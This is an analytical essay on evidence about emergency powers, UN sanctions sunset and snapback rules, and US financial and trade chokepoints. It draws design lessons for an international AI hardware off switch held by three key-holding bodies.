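Political scientists and economists have compared many countries over many years to find out whether emergency powers damage democracy, since renewal counts measure only how long the powers last. They mostly find that democratic decline is more common during emergencies, at least those that follow political conflict, but it is much less clear that the emergencies cause the decline.

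### Democracies under a state of emergency

Lührmann and Rooney wrote in *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) that nobody had statistically tested the link between states of emergency and democratic decline. They studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%. It covered the same years and number of countries, so the change probably reflects different choices about data or modelling, and neither figure is precise.

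*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) describes the method two political scientists used. They took declared emergencies from two existing sources and measured decline with ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a Gothenburg-based research project that draws on more than 3,000 country experts. The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. Their estimate accounted for other influences on democracy, including economic development and inequality.

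The measures of emergencies and democratic decline may overlap. A government that bans meetings or censors newspapers under an emergency immediately makes the country less free, and experts may lower its rating for that reason alone. Counting only substantial declines reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Lührmann and Rooney also reported that 86% of the democracies whose decline coincided with an emergency eventually collapsed. Their article gives no matching figure for declines without an emergency, so the 86% can't show that the emergency made collapse more likely.

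### What a 75% higher risk means

Democratic decline is rare, so the risk remains small even after a 75% increase. Sixty democracies observed for 43 years give at most 2,580 country-years. If all 54 declines fell within that sample, a decline began in roughly 2% of those country-years.

If the yearly risk of democratic decline is 2% without an emergency, four of 200 democracies with no emergency would begin to decline in a given year. Among 200 with an emergency, seven would. Even if emergencies caused the whole difference, four of those seven would have declined anyway.

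The gap widens the longer an emergency lasts. Over ten years, an annual risk of 2% adds up to about 18%, and one of 3.5% to about 30%. If the extra risk stays the same from year to year, the estimate is more worrying for powers that governments renew for decades than for a three-month emergency after a flood. The extra risk may not stay the same, however, since many long-lived emergencies are dormant or concern only foreign sanctions.

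### What constitutions allow

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *This time is different?* (2021), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt describe an index that scores these provisions from 0 to 1. Half of the index measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who may declare it, who must approve it, and how many kinds of event justify it. The other half measures the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media.

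In earlier work, researchers found that governments declare emergencies more often when the constitution makes it easy. Countries with no emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies even more often, usually under ordinary statutes.

Bjørnskov and Voigt then turned to natural disasters, because a government cannot stage an earthquake to gain power. Their data covered up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and they controlled for factors including the number of people affected, income, population and type of government. More people died in disasters where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers. They concluded that governments were using those powers for their own advantage and not to save lives.

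This is hard to accept because one of their own checks found much the same pattern whether or not the government had declared an emergency. Powers that a government never invoked are unlikely to have caused any deaths, so the countries with generous provisions probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how well they ran their public services.

Violations of emergency rules are a more direct measure of abuse. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2021) classified 115 of 853 declarations, about 13%, as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, ignored the constitution while it lasted, or prolonged it beyond the permitted time. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

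This measure of violations depends on how strict the rules are. If a constitution sets no time limit on emergencies, a government cannot violate one. El Salvador's emergency has lasted for years, but its monthly extensions comply with the country's time limit as its constitutional court interprets it. A strict constitution could therefore lead to more recorded violations than a lax one, even while protecting people better.

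### The pandemic as a test

Covid-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, which made it easier to compare how governments responded to the same threat. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt. *As many state of emergency declarations during the first wave* (2021), a study by researchers at Gothenburg and Stockholm, found as many declarations in the first wave as in the previous decade and linked them to weak democracy, poor preparation for a pandemic and the influence of neighbouring countries.

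Bjørnskov and Voigt followed 158 countries day by day until each declared an emergency. Their controls included recorded infections, hospital beds, income, population, democracy and the rule of law. Governments that stood to gain more power were much more likely to declare an emergency. Their main estimate implies that, if the three kinds of gain count equally, adding one in full multiplies the daily odds of a declaration by about 15, with a margin of error from about 4 to 54.

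They go too far in concluding that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, because declarations became more likely as infections rose in their own results. Their simpler comparison of democracies also complicates the finding. Among democracies whose governments had little ordinary power to rule by decree, 79% declared an emergency, whether the constitution offered large or small gains from doing so.

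Governments can use decrees in place of a formal declaration of emergency. India imposed a national lockdown by executive decree without declaring an emergency, and Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees instead of declaring one. Studies that count only formal declarations classify such countries as having had no emergency.

Bjørnskov and Voigt looked for abuse by counting 132 actions against the media, including arrests of journalists, bans on reporting and new laws against "fake news". Their abstract says many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to curtail media freedom, and some surely did. But governments that had declared an emergency were not significantly more likely to take such action than those that had not. The estimate is consistent with anything from slightly lower odds to more than double, so it can't rule out a real effect. The contents of the constitution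 seemed to matter more in autocracies. Among those whose constitutions granted generous emergency powers, 52% arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those with limited powers. Among democracies there was no clear difference.

In *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, the law professors Ginsburg and Versteeg reached a more hopeful conclusion from a survey of more than a hundred countries. They recorded the legal basis of each government's response to the pandemic and how courts, legislatures and regional governments reacted. Courts insisted on proper procedure, weighed restrictions on rights against public health, sometimes ordered governments to do more, and supervised the postponement of elections. Legislatures oversaw the executive and in some cases passed new laws. Ginsburg and Versteeg took this as evidence against the view, associated with the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, that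 law cannot restrain a government in a crisis.

Bjørnskov and Voigt replied that dozens of lawsuits also show how often governments tried to exceed their powers. Both readings can be true, since a court that strikes down a measure has both found an abuse and stopped it. Neither study can show what share of abuses the courts caught, because many would never have reached a judge. Outside checks may also work unusually well in a pandemic. Ginsburg and Versteeg note that information and the capacity to respond were spread across each country. In an AI emergency, a few companies and agencies could hold the information needed to judge the situation.

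Early in the pandemic, V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* warned that 48 countries faced a high risk of democratic decline. It cited Hungary, where parliament had just let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely. This was a forecast, so it does not show how many countries declined.

More recent work reverses one of the earlier findings. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, report that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies. A stronger rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions both raised the risk. The surprising result for the rule of law may arise because independent courts and a free press make violations easier to discover, and because democracies usually have more rules to break. Democratic governments may also have acted more carelessly in 2020 than in earlier crises, and a count of unlawful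 emergencies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether the emergency causes the decline

Lührmann and Rooney wrote that emergencies may be a symptom of democratic decline and may also worsen it. A leader who already wants to escape parliament's control has more reason to declare an emergency, and this alone could produce the link they found between emergencies and democratic decline.

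Imagine 1,000 democracies, 200 of them led by governments that want to weaken democracy. Those 200 have a 10% chance of declining in a year, and the other 800 have a 1% chance. Declaring an emergency changes neither figure. But half of the first group declare one, compared with a quarter of the second:

| | Hostile governments | Other governments | Expected declines | Rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
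| Emergency | 100 | 200 | 12 | 4.0% |
| No emergency | 100 | 600 | 16 | 2.3% |

The rate is 75% higher under an emergency, even though emergencies do no harm in this example. Controlling for income and inequality would not fix the problem, because neither measures what a leader intends.

Comparing types of crisis partly tests whether declaring an emergency is itself dangerous to democracy. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that decline was linked to emergencies over domestic, man-made events but not to those over natural disasters. If declaring an emergency were enough to cause harm, both kinds should do some damage. The difference suggests that political conflict, or the leaders who exploit it, accounts for much of the link. But governments may also use narrower powers for shorter periods after a flood than after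 a riot, in which case the powers could still be the cause.

Bjørnskov and Voigt report that countries that declared an emergency after a terrorist attack later suffered more attacks, and doubt that such emergencies work. But a government that expects more attacks has good reason to declare an emergency, so the declaration may reflect the danger.

Emergency powers can still be harmful even if causation is reversed, because a hostile leader may need them to do the damage. After Turkey's failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan could issue decrees with the force of law. Lührmann and Rooney write that his government used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. He would probably have weakened his opponents anyway, but it is hard to believe he could have done so much so quickly through ordinary legislation.

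The Israel Democracy Institute examined five stable democracies that later declined, and found that governments used formal emergency powers, equivalent powers under other names, and the language of emergency to make measures seem urgent. The comparison leaves out countries that declared emergencies and recovered, so it can show methods of abuse but not how often abuse occurs.

### Time limits and legislative approval

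None of these studies isolates the effect of a time limit. The index that Bjørnskov and Voigt use for most of their work doesn't score time limits. Citing Rome as a model, they recommend strict limits and the automatic expiry of laws passed during an emergency, but they did not test either idea. Their study of unlawful emergencies counts overstaying a limit as a violation, but it doesn't measure whether countries with limits end emergencies sooner.

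Slightly more evidence is available on legislative approval, and some of it is unfavorable. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), the published version of the study, found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. This need not mean that approval encourages abuse, because each added requirement is another rule the government can break. Peltz found abuse less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government. That fits the record of renewals, where votes mattered only when someone the executive did not control could win them.

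The research is more informative about scope than about expiry, since governments that stood to gain more power were more likely to declare emergencies during Covid. If the same applies to an AI off switch, Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures should tempt their holders less than licences that can target a single country or company. This inference deserves only modest weight because it extends a finding about governments to a very different kind of body.

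In *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) found that the way a country produces its constitution has important consequences for its emergency provisions. Drafters who fear a strong president, for example, may add a time limit but also strengthen the courts and protect the opposition. If such a country later stays democratic, researchers cannot tell from that outcome alone how much the time limit contributed, if at all.

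### What a convincing study would need

A better study would follow countries that added or removed a time limit without changing their other emergency rules, and compare them with similar countries that made no change. Ideally, the change would happen for reasons largely unrelated to the government's own plans, such as a court ruling. Rooney's *Emergency powers in democratic states* (2019) introduced a dataset of formal emergency rules in all democracies from 1800 to 2012, which could help researchers find such changes.

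Cross-country studies would need to include crises in which a government could have declared an emergency but did not, and to count decrees and ordinary laws that serve the same purpose as a declaration. They should measure democracy before the crisis, to detect a decline already under way, and again after the emergency has ended, to avoid counting temporary restrictions as permanent damage.

Sample size may be the hardest problem to solve. Suppose democracies face a 2% yearly risk of decline in ordinary times and 3.5% during an emergency, and a time limit halves that increase, lowering the risk to 2.75%. A simple comparison would need about 8,400 country-years of emergency with a time limit, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual level of statistical significance. Lührmann and Rooney's whole sample contains at most 2,580 country-years, including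 years without emergencies. Researchers would probably learn more from outcomes that occur often, such as how many months an emergency lasts or how many of its decrees remain in force a year later.

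## Time limits on United Nations sanctions

The United Nations Security Council is probably the closest existing parallel to the international bodies that would hold an AI off switch. It can order every country to stop trading with a state or selling it weapons. Some, but not all, of these sanctions have an end date. The Council has 15 members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States). A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it.

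The major powers that founded the UN saw this rule as an improvement on that of its predecessor, the League of Nations, where any council member could block action. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) attributes the League's gridlock to its unanimity requirement. Buterin's three-signature rule is closer to the League's, because AI hardware could run only if all three signing bodies agreed.

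### The reverse veto

A permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to prevent sanctions, and it can also use it to keep them in place, which is called the reverse veto. If sanctions have no end date, the Council can lift them only by passing another resolution, which one permanent member can block even if the other 14 members want the sanctions lifted.

The sanctions on Iraq are the best known example. In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned nearly all trade with it. Iraqi forces left Kuwait within seven months, but the Council kept the sanctions and tied them to further demands, above all that Iraq disarm. MERIP (1995), a publisher of research on the Middle East, noted that the resolutions were ambiguous about what Iraq had to do, so each permanent member could decide for itself whether Iraq had complied. From late 1993 France and Russia encouraged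 Iraq as it pressed for a complete end to the sanctions, but the United States and Britain would not agree. The general trade ban ended only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion overthrew the Iraqi government.

The United States and Britain had reasons to oppose lifting the sanctions, since Iraq had obstructed weapons inspectors and the sanctions probably made it harder for Iraq to rearm. But the sanctions also caused great hardship among civilians, and the Council had no scheduled vote at which their supporters had to show that they were still worth that hardship.

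The reverse veto also lets each permanent member demand concessions in return for agreeing to end sanctions. In 2003 France held up the formal end of UN sanctions on Libya while it sought more compensation for the families of people killed in the 1989 bombing of a French airliner.

In 1993, the law professor David Caron observed that the Council can do little about how hard it is to pass a resolution, but it can make a resolution easier to undo (Galbraith, 2015, *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal*). One method is a time limit. Another is a provision for ending the resolution without the agreement of all five permanent members. Caron's broader concern was legitimacy, and he wanted institutions whose ordinary procedures gave people grounds to trust them, according to *Legitimacy, Collective Authority, and Internet Governance*, an essay that applies his ideas to the bodies that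 run the internet.

### Measures with a fixed term

The Council turned to time limits partly because of Iraq. When war resumed between Ethiopia and Eritrea in May 2000, the United States proposed an arms embargo on both countries. Russia, France and others insisted that it last only 12 months, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Russia and France had been outspoken critics of the indefinite sanctions on Iraq. Russia also had a commercial interest, since it had delivered combat aircraft to both countries in 1998.

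Under *Security Council resolution 1298 (2000)*, the Council would decide after 12 months whether to extend the arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, based on whether the two governments had stopped fighting, withdrawn their forces and resumed talks. The embargo would end sooner if the UN Secretary-General reported that they had concluded a "peaceful definitive settlement". SIPRI's *UN arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea* records that they signed a peace agreement in December 2000, but the embargo continued until May 2001, when the Council acknowledged the agreement and let the embargo end. The time limit worked, although this was an easy case because the war was over.

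The change seemed large enough for the subtitle of Oette's *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (2002) to refer, prematurely, to "the end of unlimited sanctions". Opinio Juris' *For More Effective Sanctions, Time to Examine Question of Termination* (2014) found that the Council had no standard policy, but tended to use terms of 12 to 18 months for sanctions meant to manage conflicts and indefinite terms for those against terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. Supporters of an AI off switch fear a catastrophe more than a border war, so governments would probably want to give the switch an indefinite mandate too.

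Portela (2025), in *Termination of sanctions*, concludes that sunset clauses have made UN sanctions easier to end, but that governments and organisations imposing sanctions often leave some measure in place after the crisis ends. The first conclusion is plausible but hard to test, because the Council chooses fixed terms for conflicts, which may end, and indefinite terms for dangers that may not. The fixed-term sanctions might therefore have ended sooner even without expiry dates. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (2023), which introduced a dataset on how sanctions end, noted that researchers knew little about the effect of expiry dates and other design features.

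A fixed term also makes useful sanctions easier to lose. A renewal needs nine votes from the 15 members and no veto from a permanent member. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* warned that the arms embargo on South Sudan was at particular risk of ending in May 2025. The Council renewed it that month with exactly nine votes in favour and six abstentions.

Vetoes have also become more common. Permanent members vetoed 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years, according to Security Council Report. This is about three times the earlier annual rate. Fourteen of the 37 concerned the civil war in Syria, so the increase is weak evidence about sanctions in particular, but it suggests that renewals that need all five powers to agree are riskier than they were in 2000.

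### North Korea and Mali

The Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear weapons programme in 2006 and gave them no end date. In 2009 it created a panel of eight experts to help monitor them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the Secretary-General appointed the experts, who analysed information about violations for the Council's sanctions committee. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year.

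On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the resolution to renew the panel. Thirteen Security Council members voted for it and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions remained in force. Lederer (2024) of the Associated Press reported that Russia had previously agreed to the monitoring several times. By the time of the veto, it had invaded Ukraine and, according to Western governments, begun buying North Korean weapons in breach of the sanctions. In their *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024), the United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain called the veto an attempt to silence investigations into violations by North Korea "and by Russia itself".

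Russia had asked the Council to make the sanctions themselves subject to yearly renewal as well. The request had some merit, because the sanctions had been in force for more than 17 years without a vote on whether to keep them. It was also self-serving, since Russia could then have vetoed their renewal. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) describes Russia's actual veto as arguably the third step in a systematic effort to undermine the sanctions.

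The Council had split the same way seven months earlier, when 13 members voted to renew sanctions on people who obstructed Mali's peace agreement, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution. The result was different because these sanctions had a fixed term and expired, along with the panel that monitored them. In both cases one country overruled 13 others, but it could end only the measures that had expiry dates.

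The North Korean arrangement is a poor model for an off switch because the reviewers' mandate expires but the power they review does not. A body that wants to avoid scrutiny could refuse to renew the reviewers' mandate and keep its power. It would be safer to make the power expire and let the reviewers continue for as long as anyone holds it. Any one of the three bodies could then use the reverse veto to stop the other two from dismissing the reviewers. A hostile body might still withhold money or block appointments, so the reviewers would also need a guaranteed budget and a way to fill vacancies.

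Drafters could instead make the power end automatically when the reviewers' mandate does. This would prevent unsupervised control, but anyone who wanted to abolish the switch would only need to block the review, and might do so just before the switch was needed.

The comparison is limited because the North Korea panel checked whether countries obeyed the sanctions, not whether the Council had misused its authority. Closing the panel mainly weakened the sanctions, whereas losing the reviewers who supervised the key holders would give those holders more freedom. The 11 countries that set up a replacement for the panel in October 2024 could still gather their own evidence about North Korea, but outsiders would find it harder to replace reviewers who relied on access to the key holders' internal records.

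### How snapback worked

In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council had passed six resolutions on the programme, most of which imposed or tightened sanctions. Some negotiators feared that if the Council withdrew those resolutions and Iran then broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new sanctions.

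Their solution was a rule known as "snapback" in resolution 2231, by which the Council endorsed the deal. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, sets out the procedure:

1. A state that was party to the deal notified the Council of what it believed to be another party's "significant non-performance".
2. The Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions relief, unless the state withdrew its notice.
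3. If no such resolution passed, the six old resolutions applied again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The Security Council's vote was on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto would restore the sanctions. Russia and China could not prevent this on their own, because Britain, France or the United States could veto any resolution that continued the relief.

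Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October 2025 if no state had used snapback by then. The old sanctions would remain cancelled, and reimposing them would require a new vote. Inaction therefore favoured Iran over the full ten years, but inaction during the 30 days after a snapback notice would bring the sanctions back.

| Rule | If the Council cannot agree | What one permanent member can do |
|---|---|---|
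| No end date, as with Iraq | Sanctions continue | Keep them in force |
| Fixed term, as with Mali | Sanctions end | End them |
| Snapback after a valid notice, as with Iran | Sanctions return | Bring them back |

Galbraith regards triggers of this kind as a way to manage risk. A government that doubts a resolution may accept it if there is an easy way to end it, much as a sunset clause can win over a hesitant legislator. The state that holds the trigger also gains bargaining power while the resolution is in force. She thinks letting a single state use snapback was justified in the Iran deal despite the drawbacks, but that the Council should usually set a higher threshold.

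### The dispute over its use

The first attempt to use snapback failed. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to restore the sanctions in 2020. Most Council members replied that it had no right to give notice because it was no longer a party to the deal. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but almost no other country agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021. An article in Foreign Policy (2020) had warned that if Britain and France used a procedural loophole to stop the United States, other countries would use the same method against them.

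Something similar happened five years later, when France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. The coming expiry probably pushed them to act, because if they had waited past about 18 September, the 30 days would have run past the end date. They had offered to extend the snapback deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its stockpile of highly enriched uranium. They said Iran "did not engage seriously", while Iran's foreign minister said it had made good proposals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

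On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions relief won four of the nine votes it needed, from China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria, according to PBS News' *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions* (2025). China and Russia then proposed extending the deal and resolution 2231 by six months. Their proposal failed on 26 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025), and the 30 days ended the next evening.

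Russia argued that the three European countries had no right to use snapback because they had not followed the deal's dispute procedure and had imposed illegal sanctions of their own, as UN News (2025) reports. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) similarly argued that snapback was available only after the dispute procedure had failed. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020.

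The Europeans seem to have the better case on procedure. The deal called for up to 35 days of dispute resolution first, but resolution 2231 only required a party to notify the Council of what it believed to be a serious breach. It is harder to say whether a state that has broken a deal may still enforce it against others, and resolution 2231 did not authorize any court to decide that.

Governments therefore disagreed about what the law was. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Britain told the Council that all member states had to comply with the restored sanctions. Iran, China and Russia rejected the snapback, and on 18 October they declared that resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. The snapback was designed so that no permanent member could veto the return of sanctions. If the Europeans are right, the restored sanctions have no end date, and any permanent member can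 again use the reverse veto to block their removal.

### What carries over to a body that holds keys

Galbraith divides a trigger into three parts: who can use it, what standard they must apply, and how long it takes to work. Under the Iran resolution, any state party to the deal could use the trigger if it believed another had seriously failed to comply, and the trigger took 30 days to work. Any one of the three bodies could use Buterin's switch, which has no stated standard and would take at most a week.

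This is much easier to trigger than snapback, which Galbraith thought offered enough protection against arbitrary use to be lawful, "though with little room to spare". Requiring two of the three bodies to refuse before the hardware stopped would raise the threshold, but a body that alone recognised a real danger could not then stop the hardware.

A veto works the same way in any group whose members each hold one, including a group of engineers, as it does in the Council. The Council's politics may apply less to a technical body, which has no arms exports to protect and whose staff might care more about their professional reputation than about a foreign ally. But Russia's position on the North Korea panel changed because of a war in Europe. If governments appoint and pay the key holders, an unrelated dispute could likewise affect whether they sign.

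The comparison is weakest on compliance. Governments enforce UN sanctions, so they can also ignore them. Russia and China rejected the snapback of 2025, and nearly every country disregarded the American claim of 2020. A chip that needs a signature will stop without one, whatever its owner thinks of the legal argument. An off switch would therefore be far more effective than sanctions in an emergency, but countries would lose the informal protection of being able to ignore an international body when they believe it has exceeded its authority.

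A chip can check a date or a signature, but not whether someone has seriously broken an agreement. In a dispute like the one over Iran, whoever controlled the keys would get their way at least until a court or government intervened. An off switch would therefore need someone outside the three bodies who could rule on such disputes within days.

The founders of an off switch might also have only one chance to choose its defaults. Amending the UN Charter requires a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members, so each of the five can block any amendment that would weaken its veto. If the treaty behind an off switch had a similar rule, any of the three bodies could block adding an end date that the founders had left out.

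## How financial and trade controls outgrew their first purposes

The Security Council can impose sanctions only with nine votes and no veto. A single government can sometimes achieve as much alone, because most international payments and advanced chips depend on a few companies that it can command. The United States has acted alone in this way through a bank-messaging network, an emergency law from 1977 and its export licences. Officials have since used all three for purposes their creators barely considered, although written limits stopped them in a few cases.

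### How a hub becomes a weapon

Business networks tend to concentrate. A bank gains most from the messaging service that other banks already use, so the busiest service attracts more users and becomes a hub. Leaving is difficult because a rival service is of little use until many other banks move too. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that companies build such hubs for efficiency and unintentionally give governments a means of coercion.

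A state with authority over a hub can read the information passing through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To do either, a state needs legal or physical control of the hub, and it must cooperate with other governments if the hubs lie in several countries. It also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. For example, American companies carry much of the world's internet traffic, and the US has collected intelligence from them. But for years it seldom ordered them to cut other countries off, partly because it had few laws for doing so and partly because it thought an open internet served its interests.

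*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) gives a broader definition that covers any actor able to exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The three bodies in Buterin's scheme would fit that definition, although they are not states.

Political scientists such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected global networks to develop several hubs and become more balanced over time. Farrell and Newman reply that finance and the internet became more centralised. But they describe their study only as a test of plausibility, and two prominent cases can't show how often governments use hubs as weapons. Their theory is also better at explaining what a state can do to others than whether the pressure will change anyone's policy.

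Another objection is that if a state overuses a hub, others will build alternatives. Russia's central bank began building its own messaging system in 2014, and China launched a payments system in 2015. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain created a company called INSTEX to support trade with Iran despite American sanctions, but it did very little business and closed in 2023. The objection is probably right over decades, but the prospect of eventually losing users has done much less to restrain officials facing an immediate crisis.

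### SWIFT from neutral utility to sanctions tool

European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a New York competitor. SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but does not hold the money. Its founders put the headquarters near Brussels to avoid choosing between London and New York. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

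In 1992 an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was like a telephone company and that investigators should ask the banks. It maintained this position for most of the decade. After September 11 the US Treasury decided it could demand the data by subpoena, and SWIFT was badly placed to resist because it kept a full copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. The Treasury searched the records in secret until the *New York Times* revealed the programme in June 2006.

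SWIFT later reorganised its computers so that from the end of 2009 messages within Europe stayed there, which meant the US needed Europe's consent to see them. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an interim agreement by 378 votes to 196, and it accepted a revised one that July. The Parliament lacked this bargaining power while SWIFT kept a copy of the messages in Virginia. For the same reason, designers of an AI off switch should consider where each body keeps its backup keys.

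The 2010 agreement limits the use of the data to investigating terrorism and its financing. It bans data mining, requires the EU's police agency to check that each American request is narrow enough, and lets European overseers watch the searches. After an initial five-year term, it renews automatically each year unless one side gives notice, which is the reverse of how a sunset clause works.

That default soon mattered. After the Snowden leaks suggested that the NSA was also reaching SWIFT data by other routes, the European Parliament voted 280 to 254 in October 2013 to call for the agreement's suspension. The European Commission declined, and the agreement continued. If the agreement had needed the Parliament's consent again in 2015, the Parliament could at least have demanded answers first. It might still have consented, since Farrell and Newman report that the dominant coalition in EU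 politics quietly approved of the programme as long as the US shared what it found.

Governments began using SWIFT to exclude banks in 2012. An American pressure group accused SWIFT of helping Iran pay for its nuclear programme, and a US Senate committee backed sanctions against SWIFT itself. In March the EU banned SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks. SWIFT's chief executive called the disconnection "extraordinary and unprecedented". Iran made reconnection a priority in the nuclear talks, and SWIFT reconnected many of the banks in 2016.

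Farrell and Newman thought that the US would have struggled to act alone in 2012 against united European opposition. In 2018, after the US left the nuclear deal, the EU did oppose disconnecting Iranian banks from SWIFT a second time. SWIFT removed major Iranian banks anyway under the threat of American sanctions, though it said publicly that it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. A rule requiring several governments to agree is therefore weak if one of them can threaten the company that carries out the order. A government could also threaten the staff of an international body that holds keys.

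The EU moved faster against Russia. It excluded seven Russian banks from SWIFT in March 2022, within three weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, and added Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in June. It left Gazprombank connected because member states were still buying Russian gas. A step that had been extraordinary ten years earlier had become one of the first that governments considered, although these exclusions were a response to a major war and don't show that anyone abused the power.

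The EU's main economic sanctions on Russia expire every six months unless all 27 members agree to renew them. In December 2025 the EU took the largest item, about €210 billion in frozen Russian central bank assets, out of this cycle. It used an emergency provision in its treaties that requires only a qualified majority, so that Hungary could no longer release the money by refusing to renew the freeze.

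### The emergency law of 1977

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets an American president control dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and can renew the emergency every year.

For the first decade or so, presidents used IEEPA mainly against governments, including those of Iran, Nicaragua, South Africa and Libya. In 1995 President Clinton used it against groups and individuals who threatened the Middle East peace process. Later presidents applied it to terrorists worldwide, foreign hackers, and officials of the International Criminal Court. These sanctions were more precise in one respect, since freezing a trafficker's bank account harms bystanders less than embargoing a whole country. But presidents kept using the law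 for new purposes, and courts almost never questioned whether a threat was unusual or extraordinary.

Presidents also used IEEPA to get around a sunset clause. The statute behind most American export controls expired in August 2001. President Bush declared an emergency and kept its regulations in force under IEEPA, and he and his successors renewed that emergency until Congress passed a permanent export law in 2018. The expiry had almost no practical effect for those 17 years because IEEPA was broad enough to authorize the same controls.

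### An exemption that courts enforced

In 1988, after customs officers had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries, Congress barred the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, trade in publications, films, photographs and other "informational materials". Congress put the same exemption into the older law behind the embargo on Cuba.

The Treasury tried to read the exemption for informational material narrowly. In 1989, after customs officers seized Cuban paintings from a Miami collector, a federal court in Florida ruled against the government because it considered art to be informational material. The next year, however, a court in New York let the Treasury stop the broadcaster ABC from paying Cuba for the right to televise the Pan American Games. The Treasury had argued that the exemption covered only works that already existed. Congress responded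 in 1994 by extending the exemption to any format or medium of transmission.

IEEPA's exemption for informational materials mattered again in August 2020, when President Trump used the law to order a ban on dealings with the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. The company sued in Washington, and three people who made videos for the app sued in Philadelphia. Judges in both cities blocked the restrictions before the end of the year, partly because videos are informational materials. The government therefore had to go to Congress, which passed a separate law against the app in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. The exemption moved the decision from the president to Congress, though it did not protect TikTok permanently.

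### The tariff case

In early 2025 President Trump became the first president in IEEPA's 48 years to use it to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The rate on most Chinese goods rose to 145% within weeks. Before the tariffs ended, he also used the law to tax imports from Brazil, after complaining about the prosecution of its former president, and from India, for buying Russian oil. Mondaq's *Trump Imposes Section 122 Tariffs After Halting IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) lists two further orders, over Cuba and Iran, under which he had not yet imposed any tariffs.

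Seven small businesses and 12 states challenged the tariffs. The case depended on two words in a long list of powers, which allow the president to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The government argued that a tariff is a way of regulating imports. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument on 20 February by six votes to three.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution assigns taxation to Congress and that a tariff is a tax. He noted that when Congress has let presidents set tariffs, it has used words such as "duty" and has usually added caps, time limits or investigations. He also pointed out that the same phrase in IEEPA covers exports, which the Constitution forbids anyone to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional. Three of the six justices also relied on the "major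 questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before it hands over a power of great importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

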